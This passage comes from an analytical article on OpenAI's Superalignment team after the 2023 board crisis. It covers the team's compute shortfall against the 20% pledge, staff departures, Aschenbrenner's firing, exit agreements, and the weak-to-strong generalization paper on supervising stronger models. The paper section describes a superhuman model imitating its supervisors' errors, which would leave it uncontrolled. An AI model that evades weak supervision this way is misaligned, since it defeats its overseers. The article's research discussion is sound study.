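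The team went through few budget rounds, which also limits any comparison of its budgets before and after the crisis. If OpenAI used calendar quarters, it announced the team just after the third quarter of 2023 began, and it would have settled the October to December budget before the board fired Altman. The crisis could then have affected flex requests immediately, but the regular budget only from January 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team in May, during the second quarter. There were therefore about two budgets on each side of the crisis, and one unusually large project could have changed the comparison.

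### When the shortage began

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Five said its problems getting compute worsened after the crisis. One disputed this, saying the problems had existed from the start, before Sutskever took part in the firing.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If access "worsened" after November, the team probably had some trouble before then, and a shortage that began in July could still have become worse in the winter. The six people mainly disagreed about how much difference the crisis made.

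The five-to-one majority is weaker evidence than five independent observations would be, because the team was small and people who worked on it or near it had probably discussed the refusals with each other. Kahn also published his article within days of the team's dissolution, when his sources had an obvious reason to trace its problems back to the crisis. Still, they were describing events of the previous few months, and they more likely remembered a change in how often executives refused requests than invented one.

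Another report from May 2024, reproduced by the technology and security site OODA Loop, cites a person from the team who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised 20% of compute, and that the refusals blocked the team's work. The report does not date the refusals, and the person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so it adds little evidence about when the shortage began.

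### The share the team received

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, at most a tenth of the promised percentage. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman, and the blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

The article valued the promised 20% at potentially more than a billion dollars. If it was worth a billion, 1% to 2% of the same total would be worth $50 million to $100 million. That is a lot for 25 people to spend on experiments, but a small part of what OpenAI had announced.

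The two percentages may not refer to the same total. OpenAI based its pledge on the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the four people seem to have meant a share of the compute the company had at the time. If the total had doubled since July, 1% to 2% of it would have equalled 2% to 4% of the July figure. This would still be far below 20%, although the pledge ran until 2027.

The team also seems to have received poor hardware. One of its researchers told Farrow and Marantz that most of its compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". A cluster is a large group of chips connected to work on the same job. Older chips generally run experiments more slowly and have less memory, which makes them harder to use with the largest models. If the 1% to 2% was a count of chips, it overstated how much work the team could do.

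The Superalignment team's access to computing power could have worsened even without a budget cut. Each time OpenAI installed newer chips and assigned them to other teams, the Superalignment team would have fallen further behind on its older machines.

The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but in the passage thezvi quotes, it does not offer a different figure for the team's share of computing power.

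Leike took the matter to Murati. According to the article, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The article does not date this conversation, but it must have taken place between July 2023, when OpenAI made the pledge, and May 2024, when Leike resigned. Farrow and Marantz mention it before they describe the firing, but this is only weak evidence that it happened in the summer or autumn of 2023, because they do not tell the story in strict chronological order.

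If Murati said this before the crisis, it would weaken the case for blaming the crisis, because she would have given up on the pledge while Sutskever was still a director with all his influence. If she said it in 2024, she could have been making excuses for a decision that had more to do with the crisis. But the word "never" would cover the earlier months too, and she was one of the people who decided on the team's requests. The article paraphrases her, so it is hard to know how carefully she chose the word.

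thezvi concludes that "Superalignment Was Always Fake". OpenAI made a promise that was its own idea, he argues, people acted on it, and OpenAI then told them that it had never been realistic. Leike has said that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", so OpenAI did benefit from it before delivering the compute.

"Always fake" is too strong, however. Altman had argued for an in-house team in the spring of 2023, after he stopped talking about endowing a prize for alignment research, and OpenAI did create the team and give it some compute. Altman and the other executives may have meant the promise when they made it and later wanted the chips for something else. But whether they were insincere or too optimistic, they had fallen well short of a 20% share before the board fired Altman.

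### Whether Sutskever had been winning compute for the team

Kahn's sources blamed the refusals on Sutskever's loss of political capital. This is plausible, since executives are more likely to give a project computing power when a co-founder asks for it.

Sutskever's absence could explain why access got worse only if, before November, he had been getting the team compute that it would not otherwise have received. He co-led the team for more than four months while he was a director, and it still received nothing close to the pledged 20%. His absence therefore cannot be the main reason OpenAI fell so far short of the pledge.

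Sutskever could still have won smaller amounts. A budget of 2% is twice as large as one of 1%, and both are within the range the four people gave. He may also have been good at getting flex requests approved. These depended more on the executives' judgement than the regular budget did, so a conversation with Altman or Murati could have got one approved. It would be strong evidence for the political-capital explanation if the executives approved most of the team's flex requests in October and refused most of them in January. Kahn reports that they routinely refused these requests, but does not compare the two periods or describe a request that Sutskever won.

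None of Kahn's sources compared the Superalignment team's requests for computing power with those of other research teams. If other teams' requests kept succeeding while the Superalignment team's began to fail, the loss of Sutskever would be a likely cause, but if every team's requests were failing, OpenAI was probably just short of chips.

OpenAI quite likely had a general shortage of compute. It demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, and must have used a lot of compute to train and test the model in the preceding months. It also had to run ChatGPT. The executives could therefore have become stricter about the Superalignment team's requests even if Altman had never been fired.

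They could also have been punishing the team for Sutskever's vote. Murati is unlikely to have done so, since she had supplied material for his memo, but other executives took part in the decisions, and one of them may have felt differently. The political-capital explanation does not require spite, because Murati could have held nothing against the team and still found it easier to refuse Leike than Sutskever.

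According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, AGI Readiness, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her years there. When OpenAI's side asked her about the need for massive amounts of compute, she agreed that commercial products required it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

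Sutskever put more emphasis on computing power. He told the court that a computer on the scale of the human brain would cost OpenAI "a lot of dollars". "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he said, according to WIRED. He compared the effect of more computing to "the difference between an ant and a cat".

He was explaining why OpenAI needed a for-profit business, but an executive could have used a similar argument to defend giving products the best chips. Products brought in revenue and attracted investors, who paid for the computers that the safety researchers also used. But OpenAI already had a commercial business when it promised the 20%, which weakens this defence. Campbell's testimony supports the view that OpenAI's priorities were shifting over several years, in which case the crisis would explain less of the change. In these accounts, neither witness said how much compute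 the Superalignment team received or whether its share changed in November.

### How a steady share could produce a worse shortage

The team could have received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute throughout its existence and still have found it much harder to get enough after the crisis. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that OpenAI has 1,000 units of compute in total. In the autumn of 2023, the team receives 20 units and needs 25 for the experiments it wants to run. By the spring of 2024, either its needs have doubled or the executives have halved its share.

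| | Autumn 2023 | Spring 2024, needs doubled | Spring 2024, share halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's share of the total | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Units received | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Units needed | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Part of its needs met | 80% | 40% | 40% |

In the autumn, the team is 5 units short and can ask for them as flex compute. If its needs double by the spring, it is 30 units short. Suppose the executives have always been willing to approve about 5 extra units. They would grant everything the team asked for in the autumn but refuse most of its requests in the spring. It would seem to the researchers that the executives had turned against them, even though the policy hadn't changed.

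If the executives halve the share instead, the team can again run only 40% of the work it wants to do. In both cases, the team's share stays between 1% and 2%, and one researcher could truthfully say that access had worsened since the crisis while another could say that the team had been short of compute from the start.

OpenAI's total compute was probably growing, which makes it somewhat harder to argue that rising needs worsened the team's shortage. If the total had doubled to 2,000 units, a steady 2% would have given the team 40 units, enough for 80% of its doubled needs. The shortage would have worsened only if the team's needs had grown faster than the company's compute. This could easily have happened, because the team was new and researchers usually test an idea on small models before large ones. Its plan also depended on using much more compute later, once it had built an AI system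 that could do alignment research.

OpenAI could settle the matter with its quarterly budgets and its records of flex requests. A fall in the team's share in January 2024, or a sudden rise in refusals in late November, would suggest that the crisis was a cause. Without those records, it still seems likely that the five people who said access became worse are right, and that losing Sutskever contributed, mainly by making extra compute harder to get. But he had not been able to get the team the compute that OpenAI had promised, and he probably would not have succeeded in the spring of 2024 even if the board had never fired Altman.

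## Trust, loyalty and departures among safety staff

Superalignment researchers might have tolerated a shortage of compute if they had expected OpenAI to keep its 20% pledge eventually. By the spring of 2024, some of them had stopped believing what Altman and the other executives told them. One member of the team says a lawyer asked him whether the team was loyal to the company.

### What insiders told Vox

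In May 2024, days after Leike and Sutskever resigned, Samuel wrote in Vox that OpenAI had been losing safety-minded employees for months. She asked company insiders why, and they said that these employees had lost faith in Altman and doubted the company's commitment to safety, according to *I lost trust* (2024), Best of AI's summary of her article. Besides Leike and Sutskever, at least five had left since November 2023.

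Samuel counted departures only from November, so her figure cannot show whether safety staff were leaving faster than before the crisis. Safety researchers had also quit OpenAI in earlier years, including Amodei and other founders of Anthropic. The insiders' statements about Altman are more useful evidence than the number of departures.

The crisis could have lowered trust in Altman even among people who thought the directors had handled it badly. Before November, an employee who doubted him could rely on the board's power to dismiss him. When the directors used that power, staff and Microsoft forced them to agree to his return within five days. After that, such an employee had to rely much more on Altman's own word. The directors had also publicly accused him of not being candid without giving evidence, so employees had a new reason to doubt him but no way to check the accusation.

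Lawfare wrote that in November 2023 an observer could perhaps have seen the dispute as pure corporate politics, in which directors resented a powerful founder. An employee who saw it that way had no reason to trust Altman less because of the firing itself, and would have judged him by what he did next.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the team's first members, gave the fullest public account of losing confidence in the leadership. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that people could reasonably disagree about how much compute the team should have. He objected that OpenAI had made a public commitment, used it to recruit people and then not kept it. He thought the company had made the promise because something else, such as a new product, would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research, and he said this was what happened.

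He had the same complaint about security. Executives told him it was their top priority, he said, but they put other things first when protecting the company's secrets required serious resources or trade-offs.

Both complaints could have arisen without the crisis. OpenAI was already far short of the pledged 20% share of compute before the board fired Altman, and a researcher who had joined because of the pledge could have lost faith by October. But Aschenbrenner also told Patel that there were "personnel changes" after the November events, followed by "some reprioritization" and a decision not to keep the compute commitment. If he is right about the order, the team was still waiting for the compute when the crisis began and had reason to stop expecting it afterwards.

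Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", Tech Brew reported. This difference in outlook would have strained his relations with the Superalignment team at some point, even if Sutskever had not voted against him.

### The WilmerHale inquiry

The independent review that the new board had promised was the employees' best chance of learning whether the old directors had been right about Altman. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and interviewed several law firms before choosing two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. OpenAI announced the choice on 8 December 2023. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should have stayed fired would have been awkward for them. But the investigators had wide access: they interviewed dozens of people, including former directors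 and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings on 8 March 2024. The firm found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the directors' statement of 17 November accurately gave their reasons. The directors expected the firing to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. WilmerHale concluded that they were entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

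WilmerHale concluded that the directors had been honest about why they fired Altman and that they could have chosen not to fire him. Its published findings do not clear him of having misled the board. A month later, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* went further than those findings when it reported that the investigation had exonerated him.

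The finding that mattered most to safety staff was that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Taylor repeated this to reporters and called the matter "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop (2024). He also told them the old board had acted in good faith.

That account is broadly consistent with what Toner and Sutskever later said in court. But it separates trust from safety too sharply, because the directors had come to distrust Altman partly over what he told them about safety reviews. Lawfare described the old board's complaint as not trusting him to share "safety-relevant information" candidly. Whether Altman had given the board false information about a model's approval would matter to a safety researcher even if the lawyers classified it as a question of trust.

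The summary of WilmerHale's review gave OpenAI's employees no explanation of what had caused the loss of trust, as Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. WilmerHale had evaluated the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, but OpenAI did not publish the firm's conclusions about them.

Farrow and Marantz reported in the New Yorker that employees were shocked when OpenAI released no report. According to Tech Brew's account of their article, the investigating lawyers never wrote one. They gave their findings orally, so OpenAI has no report to publish later, and nobody outside those meetings can compare the summary with what the lawyers said.

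OpenAI may have had an ordinary legal reason for not providing a detailed written account of Altman's conduct, since Musk had already sued the company and could have used one. Whatever the reason, the company told employees who were waiting to hear whether they could believe Altman that it had full confidence in him, but it did not explain why the old board had lost confidence.

### Altman's return to the board

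Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary, and three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI presented them as experienced leaders of large organisations. Taylor had promised in November to look for experience in safety as well, but none of the three was an alignment researcher.

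The board now had seven members, including Altman. If Leike had complained to the board about the team's treatment, the other six members could have discussed it without Altman, but the board had just expressed full confidence in him.

OpenAI also announced a hotline for employees and contractors to report problems anonymously. In principle this was an improvement, since an employee who had written to the old directors had no such anonymity. Whether anyone on the team would use it depended on how OpenAI treated people who raised concerns. Within about a month, the company had fired Aschenbrenner, who says it had earlier disciplined him for writing to the board.

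### The chip venture

In February 2024, while WilmerHale was still investigating, Altman's plans for a chip venture caused another disagreement over how much he had told his safety staff. Aschenbrenner mentioned a report that Altman was trying to raise $7 trillion for the venture. Altman said the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike objected.

A venture on that scale concerned the Superalignment team directly. A huge supply of new chips could have let OpenAI and its competitors build much more capable systems before July 2027, the team's deadline for solving its problem. It could also have ended the shortage that was holding back the team's own experiments. Safety researchers could therefore have supported or opposed the plan, and they would have had reasons to discuss it with Altman if he had asked.

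His statement may have been partly true. OpenAI had several safety teams, and he could have spoken to someone at Preparedness or Safety Systems without involving Leike. But Leike led the team whose work depended most on how soon superintelligence arrived, so leaving him out of any serious consultation would have been odd.

The incident resembles the disputes over the GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo safety reviews. Leike may not have known about either dispute, but his email to the directors after GPT-4's release shows that he already distrusted the company's priorities months before the crisis. The chip venture gave him another reason to distrust them.

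### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

The evidence that OpenAI's leadership distrusted the team comes mostly from Aschenbrenner. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo about the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient". He feared that a foreign government could steal OpenAI's algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model.

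Aschenbrenner told Patel that he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and some members of the leadership, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident at OpenAI a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of directors. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about this, apparently because the directors had started pressing them about security. Human resources gave him a formal warning, and he said its representative also called his worries about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. He admitted he had probably not been very diplomatic.

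Press accounts have been confused about which incident prompted Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), presented the memo as a response to that breach. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the breach and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company.

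He joined when the Superalignment team had just started, months after OpenAI told its staff about the hack in April 2023. According to a correction in a footnote to the transcript on Patel's website, an earlier link was also to the wrong incident. He was probably talking about a later one. If so, OpenAI's answer about the hack does not contradict his story about the memo.

He most likely sent the memo before the crisis, since he joined in about July 2023 and wrote it that year, and only a few weeks of the year were left after Altman's reinstatement. If so, executives were already annoyed before the crisis that a member of the team had gone to the directors. The crisis could easily have increased their annoyance, because the directors dismissed Altman without warning, which gave executives more reason to wonder which employees had been talking to the board.

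OpenAI had told its staff and investors that the nonprofit's mission came first, and the directors were responsible for enforcing it. They could hardly do so if employees risked a formal warning for telling them about a danger. This weakens the defence of the company that Patel raised, which was that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command, though most employers would dislike that.

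### Aschenbrenner's firing and the question of loyalty

By Aschenbrenner's account, a company lawyer took him aside in April 2024 for a talk that quickly became hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how well OpenAI should protect AGI, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the November crisis. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues and fired him.

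OpenAI told employees Aschenbrenner had leaked information. He says that when he and others pressed for details, the company pointed to a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed before AGI. He had written it a couple of months after the Superalignment team's launch and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and he said colleagues shared safety ideas with outsiders this way all the time.

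When he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI named a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered this absurd because the company had publicly given the team four years from July 2023 to solve alignment. That deadline was not a forecast of when AGI would arrive, but Leike and Sutskever had also written publicly that superintelligence could come before 2030, so the line revealed little.

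Some later reports made the alleged leak sound more serious. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) and a Gizmodo article both said that OpenAI had accused Aschenbrenner of leaking to journalists, and both attributed this to The Information. The Information had reported that it was not clear what information he had leaked. Aschenbrenner described sharing information only with three researchers.

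He says OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during the investigation, because he could not at first remember whom he had sent the document to. By his account, it also objected to his discussing with outside researchers his view that AGI would become a government project. He says the company told him explicitly that he would have received a warning instead of losing his job if he had not already been warned over the security memo.

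OpenAI denies that it fired him over the memo. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said in a New York Times article, which The Star reprinted in July 2024, that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that raising them "did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work. OpenAI had not commented when Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* covered the interview in June. More than a week after the interview, thezvi had still seen no response and reminded readers in *OpenAI #8* that they had heard only one side.

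The two accounts of Aschenbrenner's dismissal are more compatible than they appear if OpenAI separates his concerns from the warning. A manager could truthfully say that the document was the reason for the dismissal and that a previous warning had made the penalty heavier. The distinction made no practical difference to Aschenbrenner, because he had received the warning for taking his concerns to the board.

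His account of the lawyer's questions is harder to check. He had an obvious grievance after losing his job. In the replies the press quoted, Bourgeois neither confirmed nor denied that the lawyer asked about loyalty. But his account was specific, and he admitted things that did not help him, including his own lack of tact. He also said OpenAI had no obligation to keep him, and that it would have been reasonable to let him go openly over their disagreements.

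Some of the questions have an innocent explanation. Journalists had learned a great deal about events inside OpenAI during the crisis, so a lawyer looking for leaks would naturally ask an employee what he was doing that week. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* also reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. A search for leaks less easily explains questions about the loyalty of the whole team.

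Aschenbrenner says OpenAI found the document only while searching through his files and messages, so something else probably drew the lawyer's attention first. He does not say what it was. OpenAI could have been investigating another leak or looking for a reason to dismiss him.

OpenAI fired Pavel Izmailov at the same time as Aschenbrenner, on the same general accusation. The Information reported that Izmailov worked on AI models' ability to reason through problems in steps and had also spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the employee letter, but Izmailov's name was on the copy with 702 signatures, so refusing to sign does not explain both firings.

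OpenAI had also promoted Aschenbrenner a few months before firing him, with strong praise from Sutskever. If the promotion came after the crisis, his managers cannot have held his refusal to sign very strongly against him at that point. His connection to Sutskever may have hurt him with other executives. The Information called him an ally of Sutskever, and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* placed the dismissals after an "internal power struggle", but neither gave evidence that OpenAI fired him because of this connection.

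He did not sign the letter, but he told Patel that by the Monday of the crisis he thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the employees' trust. He withheld his signature because he thought the letter did not call for an independent board. It did ask for two new independent directors, so he either wanted more than that or remembered it imperfectly. He also named Leike as one of the two most senior people who had not signed.

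Aschenbrenner's account is the only direct evidence that someone acting for OpenAI questioned the loyalty of the whole team. The lawyer probably did ask about it, but the account doesn't show whether the lawyer was repeating a suspicion held by Altman or Murati.

### Who left before the team's leaders

Five safety or governance employees who left in early 2024 appear repeatedly in accounts of the departures. They are probably the five Samuel counted.

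| Person | Left | Team | Manner | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February 2024 | Superalignment | Resigned | Lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024 | Superalignment | Fired | OpenAI: leaking. Aschenbrenner: also the security memo |
| Pavel Izmailov | April 2024 | Reasoning, after time on the safety team | Fired | OpenAI: leaking |
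| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance | Resigned | Lost trust in OpenAI's leadership |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Spring 2024 | Governance | Resigned | None in Lawfare's account |

Only Saunders and Aschenbrenner left the Superalignment team of about 25 people in the six months after the crisis, and one of them did not choose to go. Izmailov had moved to other work before he left. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe worked on AI governance, which deals with the rules and institutions for managing AI rather than the technical problem of controlling it.

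Reporters often group all five together as safety staff. Fortune (2024) reported that the departures had raised the question of whether the team responsible for AI safety was "gradually being hollowed out". But the Superalignment team still had nearly all of its researchers at the beginning of May.

None of the reasons in the table mentions Altman's firing or return. Kokotajlo said he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", as Lawfare reported. Saunders gave a similar reason when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Both men could have been thinking partly of November, but their words fit equally well with years of disappointment over products and safety. The crisis comes up explicitly only in Aschenbrenner's case, where the company's lawyer raised it.

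The insiders who told Samuel that their colleagues had lost faith in Altman may have known more than the people leaving would say publicly. They may also have attributed five separate decisions to one cause. Saunders resigned before WilmerHale finished its review, while the other four left after OpenAI had put Altman back on the board, so he had not seen all the events that preceded their departures.

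Departures continued after OpenAI dissolved the team. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left in the past several months. His count covered a larger group than the Superalignment team and included people who left after Leike, Sutskever and their team had gone, so it does not measure how many people left because of the crisis.

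### How the exit agreements kept people quiet

One reason so few former employees explained themselves is that OpenAI made silence a condition of keeping their equity. Like many technology companies, it paid employees partly in equity that vested over time, so the longer they stayed, the more of it was theirs to keep. For many of them this was most of their pay. When they left, OpenAI asked them to sign an agreement to give up legal claims against the company, never criticise it, and keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused risked losing equity that had already vested.

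OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees by excluding them from tender offers, in which the company arranged for investors to buy employees' shares. Because the shares did not trade on a stock exchange, employees mostly had to wait for one of these offers before they could sell. Someone who was excluded could own equity worth millions and have almost no way of selling it.

Since at least 2019, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it or risk losing their vested equity, so the practice did not begin as a way to silence critics of Altman's return. It became public in May 2024 because Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign even though he expected to lose his equity, gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox. Later that month, OpenAI said it would not take away anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise.

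Aschenbrenner had no vested equity to lose, because he lost his job just before his cliff, the date on which an employee's first block of equity vests. He says that OpenAI still offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed, and that he refused. When Patel suggested that someone who had signed could not have given such an interview, Aschenbrenner answered, "Quite possibly not."

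Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner provided so much of the early public criticism because both had turned down a large amount of money to keep the right to speak. People who feel strongly enough to do that are likely to be among the angriest, while a researcher who was only moderately unhappy had good reason to accept the money and stay silent. The two men's views may therefore be harsher than those of the average colleague who left.

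The agreements also affected anonymous reporting. Kahn's sources, who described the compute shortage, feared losing their equity if OpenAI identified them. They could tell him that the executives refused their requests, but the more detail they gave about a particular meeting or experiment, the more easily the company could have worked out who had talked. This may be why the accounts from May 2024 contain so few dates and names.

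Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit testified under oath, after OpenAI had released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. But the lawyers mainly called people who could discuss Altman's firing or the nonprofit's purpose, and few of them had worked on Superalignment. O'Keefe's silence in the spring of 2024 could mean that he left on good terms, had signed a non-disparagement agreement, or did not want to discuss his reasons with reporters.

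## The research the team published after the crisis

The Superalignment team published its first paper on 14 December 2023, 27 days after the board fired Altman. Three more papers by its members appeared in June and July 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team. These papers are a way to check whether the crisis cut the team off from compute, because a lack of compute should have made it hard to run experiments on large models. But a machine learning paper usually takes months, so its publication date doesn't reliably show when the researchers did the work.

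### A small model teaching a large one

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to study how to supervise a superintelligence before anyone had built one, so they used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superintelligence.

The team started with a small and a large pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had no training for a particular task. They trained the small model on a task using the correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do.

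A student that only copied its teacher would do no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better, because it was a large model that had probably learned a lot about the task in pretraining, and the teacher's labels only had to bring that knowledge out. How well this works depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. In a side experiment, students did much better than their labels when the mistakes were random, but hardly any better when the mistakes were easy for them to reproduce.

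The researchers scored each result by the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. In one experiment on recognising images, the teacher was AlexNet, the network that Sutskever was known for, which classified 56.6% of the images correctly. The student, a newer model, classified 64.2% correctly when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a score of about 0.415.

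A student can have a high score and still be inaccurate. Another student in the same experiment recovered 57.8% of its gap but classified only 60.7% of the images correctly, because its ceiling was 63.7%.

### Results on language, chess and human preferences

The main experiments used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by widely varying amounts.

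| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss" |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a series of medium-sized models in between |
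| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the same conversations without the preference labels |

The results were weakest on predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to OpenAI's own practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, trains a chatbot on scores from a reward model that makes these predictions. If the reward model recovers only a tenth of what it could have learned, the chatbot will inherit many of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

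Their best result came from the confidence loss. In ordinary training, a student is penalised whenever it disagrees with its teacher, including when the teacher is wrong. The confidence loss instead trains the student towards a mixture of the teacher's label and its own answer:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer

If the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student predicts that it is true, the method rounds the student's prediction up to 1. With α at 0.75, the highest value the researchers used, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards "true" even though the teacher rated the statement as probably false. The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student began by learning mainly from the teacher.

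This raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It helped less, and sometimes did harm, when the teacher and student were close in size. The version they tested relied on questions with only a few possible answers, so it could not be applied directly to a chatbot's free-form writing.

According to *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, GPT-4 trained in this way by a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. That was far better than its teacher but well short of GPT-4's normal performance. Kahn's description of the paper as successfully getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one overstates the result. The researchers showed that a weak model's labels could bring out some of a stronger model's abilities on test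 questions, but they did not test whether the weak model could stop the stronger one from doing something harmful.

### The paper's limits and later work

Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products. Their main worry was that a superhuman model might imitate its supervisors' mistakes much better than their student models did. Such a model would probably have been trained on a huge amount of human writing, so it could learn to predict what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer.

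They tested an extreme version of this by putting the teacher's label in the question, so the student could copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The good results on language tasks therefore depended heavily on the teacher's errors being hard for the student to copy.

The models had also probably seen people discuss similar questions online during pretraining. A superhuman model might have to work out things that no person had written down, and this knowledge could be harder to bring out. The image experiment is partial evidence against this concern, because the student models in that experiment had never seen labelled images in pretraining and still beat AlexNet.

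The paper was an oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, according to *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a page on Aschenbrenner's website, For Our Posterity. Researchers elsewhere took up the idea, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites more than a dozen follow-up papers, on subjects including computer vision, reasoning and debate.

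Later work has not solved the problem of weak-to-strong generalization. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes substantial weak-to-strong generalization as a goal that is still challenging and has no mature approaches. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that strong models fail to generalize reliably under existing methods, and that choosing better training samples from the weak model gives consistent improvements. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts which questions a strong model can already answer. The classifier was trained on one set of science questions and worked to some degree on other tasks and difficulty levels.

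Theoretical work has also helped explain why, in Burns and colleagues' experiments, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then started to learn the teacher's mistakes. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed mathematically how a simple neural network can teach a slightly more complex one. When data was plentiful, the student corrected its teacher's errors early in training, but too much training could make the student worse again.

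### The $10 million grant programme

On the same day as the paper, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman AI, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The deadline was 18 February 2024, according to For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks of that date.

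The programme shows that OpenAI was still willing to promote the team's work after Altman returned. Its listed contributors included Leike, Sutskever, Aschenbrenner and Saunders, as well as Mądry, who had resigned over Altman's firing. But OpenAI had very likely begun planning the programme before the crisis, because agreeing terms with Schmidt would have taken time.

The grants did little to increase the team's own capacity, since the money went to people outside OpenAI. They were also small compared with the 20% pledge, which was potentially worth over a billion dollars. OpenAI may have paid only part of the $10 million. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, but the comment cites no source, so it is weak evidence.

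### Papers that appeared after the team's end

The three papers published in June and July 2024 each have a footnote crediting a different part of the Superalignment team, and Leike is an author of all three. They are therefore the team's work, although OpenAI had reassigned the team's remaining staff by then.

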